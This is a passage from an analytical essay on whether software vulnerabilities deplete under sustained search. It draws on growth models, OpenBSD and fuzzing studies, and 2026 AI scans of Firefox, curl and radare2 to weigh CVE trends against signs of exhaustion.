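**Independence.** One find often leads to others. Ozment gives the example of a developer who repeatedly copies data into a buffer that is one byte too small. Someone who spots the mistake once will look for it elsewhere, and may find a dozen copies in a day. Ozment suggests treating each such burst as a single event. In *Software Security Growth Modeling* (2005), he had tried seven growth models on the OpenBSD operating system. None passed his tests until he grouped related finds, and then three did. AI agents can search an entire codebase for copies of a mistake, so their finds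 may come in large bursts.

Repeated runs of the same model may also miss the same flaws. If a model cannot recognize a kind of flaw, a hundred runs may be no better than one at finding it. Littlewood's model assumes that an endless search would eventually find every bug, so it doesn't allow for flaws with a detection rate of zero. If such flaws exist, the N in a fitted curve is at most the number of bugs that this scanner can find.

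Reliability growth models need data on search effort, which CVE records lack. Ozment thought anyone was unlikely to gather such data for vulnerabilities, because outsiders find many of them. AI scanning could help, since an operator can log every run, including those that find nothing. But an hour of computing with one AI model isn't equivalent to an hour with another, and one operator's logs leave out everyone else's searches.

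### What happens when the scanner improves?

A better model, or a better harness around it, raises detection rates and can make bug discovery speed up again after it has slowed. The size of the gain depends on whether the new scanner is only faster or easily finds different bugs from the old one.

After 100 units of search, the program with unequal rates has about 100 bugs left. If a new scanner detects every bug at ten times the old rate, each unit of its search is worth ten units of the old one, so it continues along the same curve ten times as fast. If instead the new scanner is no stronger on average than the old one was at the start, but its rates are unrelated to the old rates, each remaining bug in effect gets a new draw from the original gamma distribution. Many bugs that the old scanner was very unlikely to find are then easy to find.

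| Scanner used after the first 100 units | Initial finds per unit | Finds in the next unit | Finds in the next 10 units | Bugs then left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scanner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 95 |
| Ten times faster on every bug | 5 | 5 | 29 | 71 |
| Same average strength at the start, unrelated rates | 50 | 29 | 70 | 30 |

The unrelated scanner finds bugs at 100 times the old rate, even though it would do no better than the old scanner on a new program. Its returns then diminish too, as it finds 29 bugs in the first unit and about 40 in the next nine combined. A real upgrade is likely to fall between the last two rows, because flaws that are hard for one language model to find are probably often hard for the next. It may also find flaws that the old scanner could never have found, in which case more flaws were left than the old curve could have shown.

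Software testers knew of this effect before AI. Brady and colleagues report from experience that a debugging team quickly reaches diminishing returns, but that another tester who takes over the software often finds several important bugs quickly. This evidence is anecdotal, but their model gives a reason to expect the pattern. If testers run all their tests on one-tenth of a uniform program, that part improves as much as it would if they spread ten times as many tests over the whole program, and the rest doesn't improve at all. A new harness that sends the same language model to neglected files could speed up bug discovery again in the same way. Maganti's project at Google is probably an example of changing the method, since AI found 17 real problems in code that fuzzers had already tested.

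For the same reason, a mixture of methods can leave fewer bugs than one method used for longer. In the example, 20 units of search with one scanner leave about 218 of the original 1,000 bugs, while 10 units with each of two unrelated scanners leave about 91. The advantage shrinks as the methods become more alike, and disappears if exactly the same bugs are easy to find with each. Brady and colleagues also recommend having different testers work in parallel rather than one after another, because each then finds bugs more often.

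A restart can also make the trend in finds mislead in the opposite direction. When finds rise from one every two units to dozens per unit, someone who saw only the monthly totals might think the code had become worse, when only the search had changed. An attacker who searches differently from the defender can benefit from the same rise in finds.

### What if developers keep adding bugs?

When new bugs keep arriving, the number left depends on a balance between inflow and removal. Let V be the number of vulnerabilities in a codebase, I the number that developers add each year, and r the removal rate, meaning the fraction of existing vulnerabilities that defenders find and repair per year. Then

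dV/dt = I − rV

The number stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at V = I/r. From any starting number V₀, the path towards that level is

V(t) = I/r + (V₀ − I/r)e^(−rt).

Brady and colleagues use this kind of equation to model harmful mutations, which enter a population at a steady rate while natural selection removes them, and the same math applies to bugs.

Suppose developers add 100 vulnerabilities a year and the removal rate is 0.2 per year. The codebase settles at 500 vulnerabilities. If AI scanning raises the removal rate to 0.5, the number falls towards 200, with half of the remaining gap closing every 1.4 years. Repairs jump from 100 a year to 250 and gradually fall back to 100, since in the long run defenders can't remove more vulnerabilities than developers add.

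The number of finds would therefore be the same before AI scanning began and long afterward, although the codebase would have 60% fewer vulnerabilities. If AI-written code also doubled the inflow, the number of vulnerabilities would settle at 400, and most of the improvement would disappear. If defenders repaired only half of what they found, r would halve and the number of vulnerabilities would settle at twice the level.

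Unequal detection rates make the equation less reassuring. The number of bugs at each level of difficulty settles at that level's inflow divided by its removal rate, so the hardest bugs pile up the most. With the gamma rates used earlier, the total never settles. If a program starts with no bugs and developers add ten per unit of search, it has about 181 after 100 units. By then the scanner is finding about nine bugs for every ten that developers add, so it seems to be almost keeping up, but the total continues to rise.

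In practice, developers also delete or rewrite old code, which removes some bugs that nobody has found. If they replaced 1% of the code per unit of search, the number of unfound bugs would settle at about 159. The scanner would find about 8.4 of the ten bugs added in each unit, and rewriting would remove the other 1.6.

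## Did vulnerabilities run out under earlier methods?

There is no well-documented case of a large program running out of vulnerabilities. In the best-studied program, the operating system OpenBSD, reports of flaws in old code fell by about half over seven and a half years. Fuzzers and bounty hunters find fewer and fewer flaws when they keep searching the same code in the same way. But developers keep adding flaws along with new code, and new searchers and techniques have repeatedly found flaws that earlier ones missed.

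### Does finding vulnerabilities make software safer?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Rescorla questioned whether the effort spent on finding vulnerabilities was making software safer. Fixing a flaw usually means publishing it, which alerts attackers, and many users are slow to install fixes. He therefore compared two choices for someone who has just found a flaw.

Let p be the chance that attackers will find the same flaw on their own, C_pub the cost of attacks once the flaw is public, and C_priv the extra cost of attacks while only attackers know about it. Reporting the flaw leads to a cost of C_pub. Keeping quiet leads to an expected cost of p(C_priv + C_pub). Reporting is the better choice only if

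p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If the supply of flaws is practically endless and people come across them at random, two searchers will almost never find the same one, so p is close to zero and reporting does more harm than good. On this argument, finding flaws is worthwhile only if the supply is shrinking.

Rescorla looked for a decline in the rate of discovery using a May 2003 copy of ICAT, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database. He counted the flaws found in four operating systems each quarter after release and fitted exponential curves to the counts. The last column converts his results into the time the discovery rate would take to halve.

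| System | Release | Flaws found | Time for the find rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | No curve could be fitted |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | 8.4 years |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | 2.1 years |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | 1.7 years |

None of these declines was statistically significant, so Rescorla could not rule out a constant rate of finds. But the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a fairly fast decline either. For FreeBSD and Red Hat, the standard error was almost as large as the estimate. With only 39 or 51 flaws, the analysis could easily have failed to detect a decline even if the rate of finds was really halving every two years.

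He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year they first appeared in released software. Of the four years he tested, 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. Pooling all the flaws gave a half-life of about 2.5 years, but he thought this exaggerated any decline, because software released late in the study could not yet have old flaws. Severe flaws did not run out faster than the rest.

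Rescorla was not persuaded that reporting vulnerabilities was worthwhile, even with a slow decline. Keeping quiet postpones the attacks, and people generally prefer a loss later to the same loss now. If a loss counts for 3% less with each year of delay, reporting is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would cause at least 12% more damage than a public report. If it counts for 12% less, the attacker's discovery would have to cause about 52% more. He thought even 12% more damage was unlikely, because secret exploits seemed to leak within about a month, while many machines stayed unpatched for much longer.

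Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to installing fixes faster and recovering from attacks. He limited his argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaws, and said that research on new kinds of vulnerabilities and on automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. He added that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it. His conclusion therefore does not directly apply to AI scanning, which is a form of automatic discovery.

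### What did better data from OpenBSD show?

A year later, Ozment argued in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* that ICAT was too unreliable for this purpose. Its dates could be wrong by several months, and it omitted many flaws from before September 1999, when the CVE catalogue began. People who reported flaws often tested only the latest version of a program, which made old flaws look new.

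Ozment turned to OpenBSD, whose developers put security first and publish every change to their code. He read the code's history to find when developers introduced and fixed each flaw. People had found 39 flaws in version 2.2 during its first 30 months. Two growth models fitted these finds acceptably, giving estimates of about 4 and about 11 remaining flaws.

Both forecasts soon proved far too low. When Ozment extended the data to 54 months, he counted 15 more flaws in 2001 and the first five months of 2002, in addition to those from the second half of 2000. The longer study's use of more databases can hardly explain such a large gap. A trend test on the longer data could not rule out that flaws were being found at a constant rate. Ozment later added a note to his first paper saying that the decline had started later and been slower than he had estimated.

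The fullest study of this kind, *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), followed OpenBSD for seven and a half years and fifteen releases, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. It traced 140 vulnerabilities to the release that introduced them. Of these, 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3.

Old flaws made up most of the total because most of the system's code was old. At least 61% of the lines in the last release had not changed since the first. The old code was not noticeably worse than the new. Within four years of release, people had reported 5.8 flaws per million lines in version 2.3 and about 6.2 per million in the code that developers added or changed over the next seven releases.

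To test for depletion, Ozment and Schechter looked only at flaws that were present from the start, so flaws in new code could not hide a decline. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the study and 28 in the second half. In the best-fitting growth model, the expected gap between reports grew from about 20 days to about 42. A trend test also showed a decline, which became statistically significant by the end of the sixth year.

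The decline was slow, however. Half of the reported flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the release of version 2.3, and the true median lifetime is higher if some flaws were still undiscovered. Under the same model, people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws. That figure is doubtful because calculating it requires a finite total number of flaws, which Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model doesn't have in its usual form.

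It is also unclear how much of the decline came from depletion, because nobody recorded how hard people were searching. Ozment thought that interest in vulnerabilities had grown sharply between 1997 and 2002. If so, the number of flaws found per hour of searching fell by more than half. But searchers might have lost interest in old code, which would reduce reports even if the flaws were still there. The counting rules could exaggerate the decline too, since Ozment and Schechter counted some bundles of related fixes as a single flaw.

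*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and counted 263 vulnerabilities over 22 years. If it counted flaws in roughly the same way as the earlier study, reports fell from about 19 a year before late 2005 to between 8 and 9 a year afterwards. People were still finding vulnerabilities in one of the most carefully audited operating systems after more than two decades, though the total includes flaws in new code.

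They also studied 1,630 vulnerabilities in Firefox from 2011 to 2020 and concluded that both Firefox and OpenBSD became more secure over time. They did not find that today's developers necessarily write more secure code, so repairs may account for much of the improvement. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line as OpenBSD, even though its flaws survived for less time on average. A program can therefore have many short-lived flaws if developers add them quickly and searchers find them quickly.

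### Why do whole projects show less of a decline?

Studies that count every fix in a project, including fixes to new code, are less encouraging. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) examined fixes in Mozilla and two Apache programs, the web server httpd and the application server Tomcat. They expected fixes to become rarer, because economic models of security generally assume diminishing returns. The rate of fixes in httpd peaked in 2005 but had been roughly constant since 2007, and the rate in Tomcat was rising.

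Mozilla's rate of vulnerability fixes fell by 93%, from about 1.4 a day to fewer than 0.1, as its developers were moving their work to a different code repository. All kinds of changes had become rare in the old one. Neuhaus and Plattner attributed the fall to this move and concluded that the supply of easily fixable vulnerabilities did not seem to be running out.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. The rate of fixes eventually matches the rate at which developers add flaws, however many flaws remain, so a steady rate of fixes is consistent with the decline in OpenBSD's old code. Neuhaus and Plattner also could not match a third of httpd's vulnerabilities, or three-quarters of Tomcat's, to a fix.

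### How long do vulnerabilities survive?

The largest study of vulnerability lifetimes, by Alexopoulos and colleagues in 2022, covers a wider range of open-source projects. It estimated that a vulnerability stays in the code for about four years on average before developers fix it. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the open-source basis of the Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution.

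An exponential distribution with a mean of four years has a median of about 2.8 years, close to Rescorla's half-life of 2.5 years and the OpenBSD median of at least 2.6 years, although the three studies used different data and measured from different starting points. All three figures cover only flaws that someone found. A flaw that has gone unnoticed for 20 years has no recorded lifetime, so it cannot raise the average.

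In 2024, Google used exponential lifetimes like these to estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer memory-safety vulnerabilities per line than new code. The lower figure corresponds to a mean lifetime of about 4.1 years, and the higher one to about 2.5 years, which is closer to what Google saw in Android and Chromium.

If old code does improve at this rate, developers can remove many flaws without rewriting it, by writing new code in languages that prevent memory errors. Android's record fits this prediction. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as more of its new code used such languages. This is only indirect evidence that old code improves, because the share could also have fallen if other kinds of flaw had become more common.

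### How quickly does fuzzing run dry?

Fuzzing gives a cleaner view of diminishing returns because computing time measures the effort directly. Most modern fuzzers work in a loop:

1. Pick an input, such as an image file, from a pool of samples and alter it at random.
2. Run the program on the altered input and report any crash or other error.
3. If the input caused no error but reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the pool.

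The third step lets the fuzzer gradually reach deeper parts of the program, but it may still need an enormous number of attempts to reach code that runs only on a very unusual input.

In 2020, Böhme and Falk measured how adding machines affects fuzzing. They ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Doubling the machines let a fuzzer find the same bugs in half the time. But finding each additional bug in the same time multiplied the number of machines needed by a roughly constant factor.

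If that factor is two, for example, finding one more bug in a day takes twice as many machines, and finding ten more takes 1,024 times as many. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer as a defender, but with ten times the computing power, would find only about three more bugs.

The pattern matches the slow decline that Brady and colleagues expected in large programs, where each tenfold increase in search finds about the same number of new bugs.

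OSS-Fuzz keeps fuzzing projects for years as their code changes. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined its reports on 316 projects from May 2016 to October 2020. OSS-Fuzz found half of the bugs within 5 days of their entering the code, and half of the bugs that developers fixed were fixed within about 5 days of being found. Much of what OSS-Fuzz found was therefore probably newly added bugs rather than an old stock that it was slowly using up.

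The fuzzers took a median of 0.6 days to find bugs that they ran into constantly, but 32 days to find inputs that made a program run for too long. Ding and Le Goues describe the detection times as exponentially distributed, which would mean that all bugs were about equally easy to find. They cite a goodness-of-fit test with an extremely small p-value, but in the standard version of that test, a small p-value is evidence against an exponential distribution. The large differences between types of bug also suggest a mixture of easy and hard ones.

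In the projects with more than 200 bugs, discoveries often came in bursts separated by slow stretches. OSS-Fuzz contributes to this by giving more computing time to tests that are currently reaching new code. Some bugs probably contribute too, by crashing the program so often that the fuzzer rarely reaches the code behind them. About 11% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz checked for this problem were such "fuzz blockers". Fixing one can let the fuzzer reach a new part of the program, but developers took a median of 12 days to fix a blocker, compared with 4 for other bugs. A few months with few discoveries are therefore weak evidence that a program has few bugs left.

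Finding a bug also did not always lead to a fix. When Ding and Le Goues collected their data, 22% of the bugs had no confirmed fix, and half of these had been known, publicly or privately, for more than 437 days. Most bugs that the fuzzers could not reproduce reliably remained unfixed. Some of those may not have been real faults, but others would have left the code as vulnerable as before.

*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (2023) analysed 44,102 OSS-Fuzz reports and found that bugs survived for a median of 324 days, compared with 5 days in Ding and Le Goues's study. It dated each bug from the change that probably introduced it, while Ding and Le Goues dated it from when the fuzzer's test began to fail. A bug can be in the code for a long time before anyone writes a test that reaches it, so much of the difference may be time when the fuzzer was not testing the faulty code.

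### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Rescorla's argument depended on independent discoveries of the same flaw being rare. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, Rescorla called this an open question that had not been studied enough. Ozment then looked for cases in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004, which name the people who reported each flaw. He checked public statements and wrote to the finders to learn who had worked independently.

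Of 182 flaws with a named finder, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders. In one case, three people reported the same flaw to Microsoft within about two months. The true rate was probably higher, because Microsoft did not necessarily credit every finder, and once a fix was public, nobody could show that they had rediscovered the flaw independently.

Two 2017 studies differed widely on how often different people find the same vulnerability. The research organisation RAND examined about 200 exploits for flaws unknown to vendors, and estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 reported vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and Android, and estimated that searchers rediscovered 15% to 20% within a year.

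The two groups counted different kinds of flaw. RAND's came from a private collection whose owners had good reason to keep flaws that others were unlikely to find, and RAND could not count rediscoveries that were kept secret. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that had already been reported in popular products, which many people were searching at the same time, often for rewards. Easy flaws were probably much more common in their sample.

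Ozment's 7.7% covers a much shorter time than RAND's similar figure. He thought Microsoft usually took less than three months to produce a fix. If searchers kept rediscovering flaws at the same rate for a year, the total would be about 27%. This is a rough figure, because the easiest flaws would be rediscovered first and the rate would then fall.

These differences greatly affect the result of Rescorla's inequality. At 5.7% a year, a flaw has about a 44% chance of rediscovery within ten years. If all rediscoverers were attackers, reporting the flaw would reduce total harm only if secret attacks would do at least 1.25 times as much harm as public ones. At 15% a year, the chance is about 80%, and secret attacks would need to do only a quarter as much harm as public ones. Both calculations ignore the value of delay, which favours not reporting the flaw.

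A program may still have many flaws left even if people often rediscover the same ones. Rescorla suggested that some flaws may be obvious enough for several people to find, while a much larger group remains almost entirely undiscovered. Searchers would then keep finding the obvious flaws without reducing the total much.

### What made the finds pick up again?

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, show how much a new searcher can add. In 2017, Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public bounty programmes and found that each further discovery in a programme became harder for the same researcher. Programmes relied on newcomers to keep reports coming in. Brady and colleagues similarly observed that a new tester often finds bugs quickly after a team has slowed down.

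Maillart and colleagues also found that researchers had a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where nobody had yet found the easy vulnerabilities. Reports to an old programme can therefore stop because researchers have left, and the owner might take the lack of reports as a sign of security.

Searchers can also produce a burst of discoveries by turning to a part of the software that others had ignored. Ozment describes how people began to examine the image-reading code in graphics libraries and, between August and October 2004, published 22 vulnerabilities in libraries used by Windows, Linux and similar systems. A newly recognised type of mistake can have the same effect, because people go back through familiar programs to look for it.

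Careful audits have missed flaws as well. Rescorla mentions OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, which inherited much of its code from an older program called SSH. The OpenSSH team had audited the code, but people later found several vulnerabilities that dated back to SSH.

Sometimes changing a fuzzer's goal is enough to make bugs easier to find. Ding and Le Goues suggest that ordinary fuzzers are slow to find inputs that make a program run for too long because they reward reaching new code, and repeating a loop a million times doesn't reach any. Researchers have built specialised fuzzers that reward long running times instead, and these can guide the search towards such bugs more effectively.

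In all of these cases, the search had slowed partly because of who was searching or what they were looking for. After a change, people found vulnerabilities that more of the same effort would have found slowly or not at all. But people remember and publish the changes that worked. A new technique that found nothing in a heavily searched program would leave no CVE records, so the typical gain from changing methods is probably smaller than in these examples.

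## Are AI scans starting to find less?

By November 2026, AI scans were not clearly finding less. In both Firefox and curl, Anthropic's models found more real problems in a later scan than in an earlier one, and the monthly number of CVE records was still rising. The main hint of a limit is that almost all the vulnerabilities people now find in curl are minor. But each scan used a different model, harness or amount of effort from the one before, so it is hard to tell whether the results changed because of the code or only because of how it was searched.

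The table lists the main AI scans of Firefox, curl and radare2, a free tool for analysing compiled programs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview are Anthropic models, and Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. OSS Scanner is Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects that sign up.

| Project and date | Model or tool | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
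| Firefox, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's own tests, with two weeks of reports | 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities |
| Firefox, by April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Mozilla's harness, which runs a test for each suspected flaw | 271 vulnerabilities (180 high severity, 80 moderate, 11 low) |
| curl, autumn 2025 | ZeroPath and AISLE | Commercial AI code analysers | Over 400 suspected problems, mostly minor |
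| curl, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Agents read the code, then reread it to check each finding | 1 low-severity vulnerability and about 20 other bugs |
| curl, November 2026 | OSS Scanner | Many reports came with code that triggers the problem | 5 low-severity vulnerabilities and 36 other bugs |
| radare2, October 2026 | OSS Scanner | The harness builds and runs the program to check each finding | 372 reports |

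### Firefox and the jump from 22 flaws to 271

The first Firefox scan left many more flaws than it found. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) describes the 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, while testing Opus 4.6. Two months later, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that an attacker could use the 180 high-severity flaws among them against anyone who merely visited a malicious page.

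Mythos Preview was a stronger model, but Mozilla had also built a better harness. According to a summary by daily.dev, the harness runs on top of Mozilla's existing fuzzing system and divides the work among many temporary virtual machines, each searching a particular area of the code. The agent writes and runs a test case to check whether a suspected flaw is real. Mozilla started this work with Opus 4.6, so the older model might have found some of the 271 flaws if Mozilla had kept using it with the new harness.

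The rise also extended beyond one model. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox vulnerabilities in April, five times as many as in March and nearly 20 times the 2025 average of 21.5 a month. Without the 271, there were still 152 fixes, about seven times the 2025 average. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits other AI models, which may account for part of the remaining increase.

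A burst of fixes doesn't show whether Mozilla has removed nine-tenths of the flaws or one-tenth. To find out, Mozilla would need to run the same model and harness over the same code again, for about as long, and count the flaws that the first run missed.

### A year of AI scans on curl

The record for curl is longer. *A new breed of analyzers*, by Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads the project, describes how AI tools first found real flaws in curl. His team already ran several conventional analysers and a fuzzer, and fixed every warning they gave. In September 2025, a researcher using ZeroPath still sent a list of more than 200 potential problems. The team made about 50 fixes from it and dismissed the rest as false alarms or too minor to matter. Later lists brought the total to over 400 potential problems.

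Stenberg thinks the tools found so much partly because they can read code without building the program first. Developers can build curl in very many configurations for different systems, and conventional analysers had barely examined some of the code. Many of the early finds were therefore in neglected parts of a heavily tested project.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Someone with access to Mythos Preview then scanned curl's code for Stenberg. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that the documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. Stenberg noted that the earlier tools had found more, which he thought natural because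 there were more bugs left to find then, and easier ones.

The next curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, so other searches found at least 17 of them. That makes that scan weaker evidence of depletion than it looks on its own. The table gives the number fixed in each release of 2026, based on Stenberg's announcements.

| Release | Month | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Fixed per week |
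|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.18.0 | January | 63 | 6 | 0.7 |
| 8.19.0 | March | 63 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 8.20.0 | April | 49 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 8.21.0 | June | 56 | 18 | 2.3 |
| 8.22.0 | September | 70 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 8.23.0 | October | 42 | 22 | 3.7 |

The dip in September is misleading because curl's maintainers took a break from vulnerability reports for all of July. The last two releases together fixed 31 vulnerabilities in 16 weeks, which is 1.9 a week, or 2.7 a week excluding July. So the rate after June was slightly lower or slightly higher than in the June release, depending on how many people held their reports until August.

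curl's vulnerability count for 2026 has grown faster than Stenberg first expected. In April, he thought the project might publish close to 50 that year. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) raised the estimate to at least 60 and noted that reports were arriving more than once a day, four to five times as often as in 2024. By mid-October, the total was already 67.

Severity has changed much less. Almost all of these flaws were of low or medium severity, but that was also true before AI scanning. Stenberg (2026) says in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl project had published only two high-severity flaws since 2021. When such flaws turn up only every few years, several scans without one are weak evidence that AI has already found them all.

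The October release then fixed a third flaw, a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Under rare conditions, it let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to that server over HTTP/2, a common web protocol. In *A UAF turned RCE*, Stenberg credits the discovery to a researcher at Anthropic who was using OSS Scanner. In May, the Mythos Preview report had listed curl's HTTP/2 code as covered and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities. If the flaw was already there, an Anthropic scan missed it four months before another one found it.

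In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, which Stenberg reviews in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was wrong. Its proposed fix would have introduced the flaw it described.

OSS Scanner found 41 real problems in all, about twice as many as the Mythos Preview scan found in May, even though developers had fixed hundreds of bugs in between. It also reported 23 ordinary bugs that the team had not yet checked. So it was still finding many bugs to fix, but few that an attacker could use.

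The maintainers had recently started classifying more of the unlikely or trivial problems as ordinary bugs, which lowers the count of vulnerabilities. In April, about 15% or 16% of reports to curl turned out to be vulnerabilities. At that rate, about seven of the 45 reports would have been vulnerabilities, rather than five. That difference is small enough to be chance, so it is not a sign that the flaws were running out.

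Stenberg says many recent reports involve combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. The number of combinations is almost unlimited, so AI could keep finding such problems for years without making curl's users noticeably safer. He has suggested that curl may reconsider its place in Anthropic's programme if the findings stay this trivial.

### radare2 after an earlier AI clean-up

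The radare2 reports show that one AI search can miss many bugs that another finds. In *Myths in R2Land*, radare2's maintainer, pancake (2026), writes that he had already fixed the bugs he found earlier in the year with early access to Daybreak, OpenAI's security programme. He then signed up for OSS Scanner and received 372 reports two weeks later. He found no false positives among them.

He gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds radare2 with a tool that detects misuse of memory, runs it, produces inputs that trigger each flaw and verifies the result. He thinks his instructions to the scanner also helped it find some obscure flaws. The second search therefore differed from the first in its model, harness and instructions. This makes it similar to the scanner with unrelated detection rates in the earlier example.

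radare2 has more than a million lines of code, so the scan produced at most about 0.37 reports per thousand lines. The November scan of curl produced about 0.25. That is a surprisingly small gap, given how much more attention curl had received. But curl's maintainers accepted only one in nine of their reports as vulnerabilities, and pancake may have used a more generous standard.

During his follow-up work, one report could lead him to another four bugs of the same kind, and the list grew to roughly 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would require redesigning parts of the program. Treating these as 1,500 independent discoveries would greatly overestimate how many separate mistakes the scanner had found.

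### Was it a better model or a bigger budget?

Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 and included up to $100 million in usage credits. A large increase in search effort would have turned up more vulnerabilities even if the model were no better than earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of more searching from the effect of a better model.

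Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the high- and critical-severity CVE records of 21 notable organisations. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at writing exploits, and its scores on security tests were about seven months ahead of the previous trend. But those tests mostly measure what a model can do with a flaw that has already been identified. The best models had nearly mastered every public test of finding flaws in source code.

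Other evidence suggested that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising them may be much easier than finding them, if the models saw only the relevant code. Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. Its advantage seemed to be more in avoiding false alarms and judging severity.

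Epoch AI also used the May scan of curl as a hard test, and inferred that earlier AI tools seemed to have already found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could. That is doubtful, because OSS Scanner found a high-severity flaw in September and 41 more problems in November. Stenberg does not think Anthropic says which model the scanner uses, but if it was a version of Mythos, the May scan found far less than that family of models could.

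Project Glasswing's totals don't settle the question either. By May it had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws, but outside firms had assessed only 1,752 findings. Lbath and colleagues report that the firms confirmed 90.6% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities by November, but that total depends on how fast people could check and send the findings as well as how fast the model produced them. Reports could therefore slow down because reviewers were busy, even if the model was finding flaws at the same rate.

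Falling prices can hide diminishing returns too. Lbath and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that, two years after models first reach a given level of performance, the price of that performance is falling about 4.7-fold a year. At that rate, a constant budget would buy 4.7 times as much searching each year as the year before.

Suppose the find rate falls as k/t, the slow decline that Brady and colleagues expected in large programs, where t is the total search so far. If that total grows 4.7-fold each year, each year's search finds k × ln(4.7), or about 1.5 × k, new flaws. The yearly count can therefore stay steady on a steady budget even though each unit of search finds only about a fifth as many flaws as it did a year earlier.

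### Do CVE records show any sign of exhaustion?

The number of published vulnerabilities across all software has grown very fast. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Every class of vulnerability became more common.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. Only 2,290 of the 2026 records name an AI system as a finder, which is between 2.4% and 2.8% of records in each quarter. That is up from 268 in all of 2025, but it is a lower bound because most records name no tool. For comparison, Stenberg says AI was involved to some extent in all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports that curl had recently received by October.

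More people are also searching. People who had never been credited before received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. The number of credited finders grew 2.6-fold, while the number of records that name a finder grew 2.1-fold, so the average number of records per finder fell by about a fifth. The average may have fallen because flaws were getting harder to find, or because many newcomers had only one find each.

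The share of records rated critical or high rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026, so the new records are not mostly trivial, unlike those in curl. The share still rises when Lbath and colleagues compare the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Records that credit AI had about the same share of severe flaws as other records from the same issuers, so AI does not appear to be finding especially minor flaws in general.

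From July to October 2026, people also reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025. Most of that increase followed the overall rise in records, but the share of old bugs among those with known ages also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that bugs were running out in the code they could date. That code is a narrow sample, because they knew the age of most bugs in the Linux kernel but only 2% to 3% of bugs elsewhere.

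The total number of flaws found can also rise while individual projects are running out of them. Suppose AI scans find 100 flaws in each project in its first month and half as many in each month after that. If ten projects start every month, the monthly total climbs from 1,000 towards 2,000 and starts to fall only when there are no new projects left to scan. Reports of ten-year-old bugs would be common throughout, because much of the newly scanned code would be old.

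Counting a single vendor's fixes avoids this mixing of projects. Lbath and colleagues list Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft as vendors that shipped many times more fixes for their own code after scanning it, but they point out that the number of fixes doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities remain.

Their paper also includes a chart in which AI-credited records eventually peak and decline, but the decline is a scenario, not a measurement. Those records grew 8.8-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026. In the scenario, growth slows until the number of records peaks when three practitioners expect the surge to end. The number then halves every 10 to 24 months, a range based on what happened after earlier audits and the introduction of fuzzing. The chart isn't independent evidence for the practitioners' forecasts, because it uses them to date the peak.

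### Who expects the surge to end?

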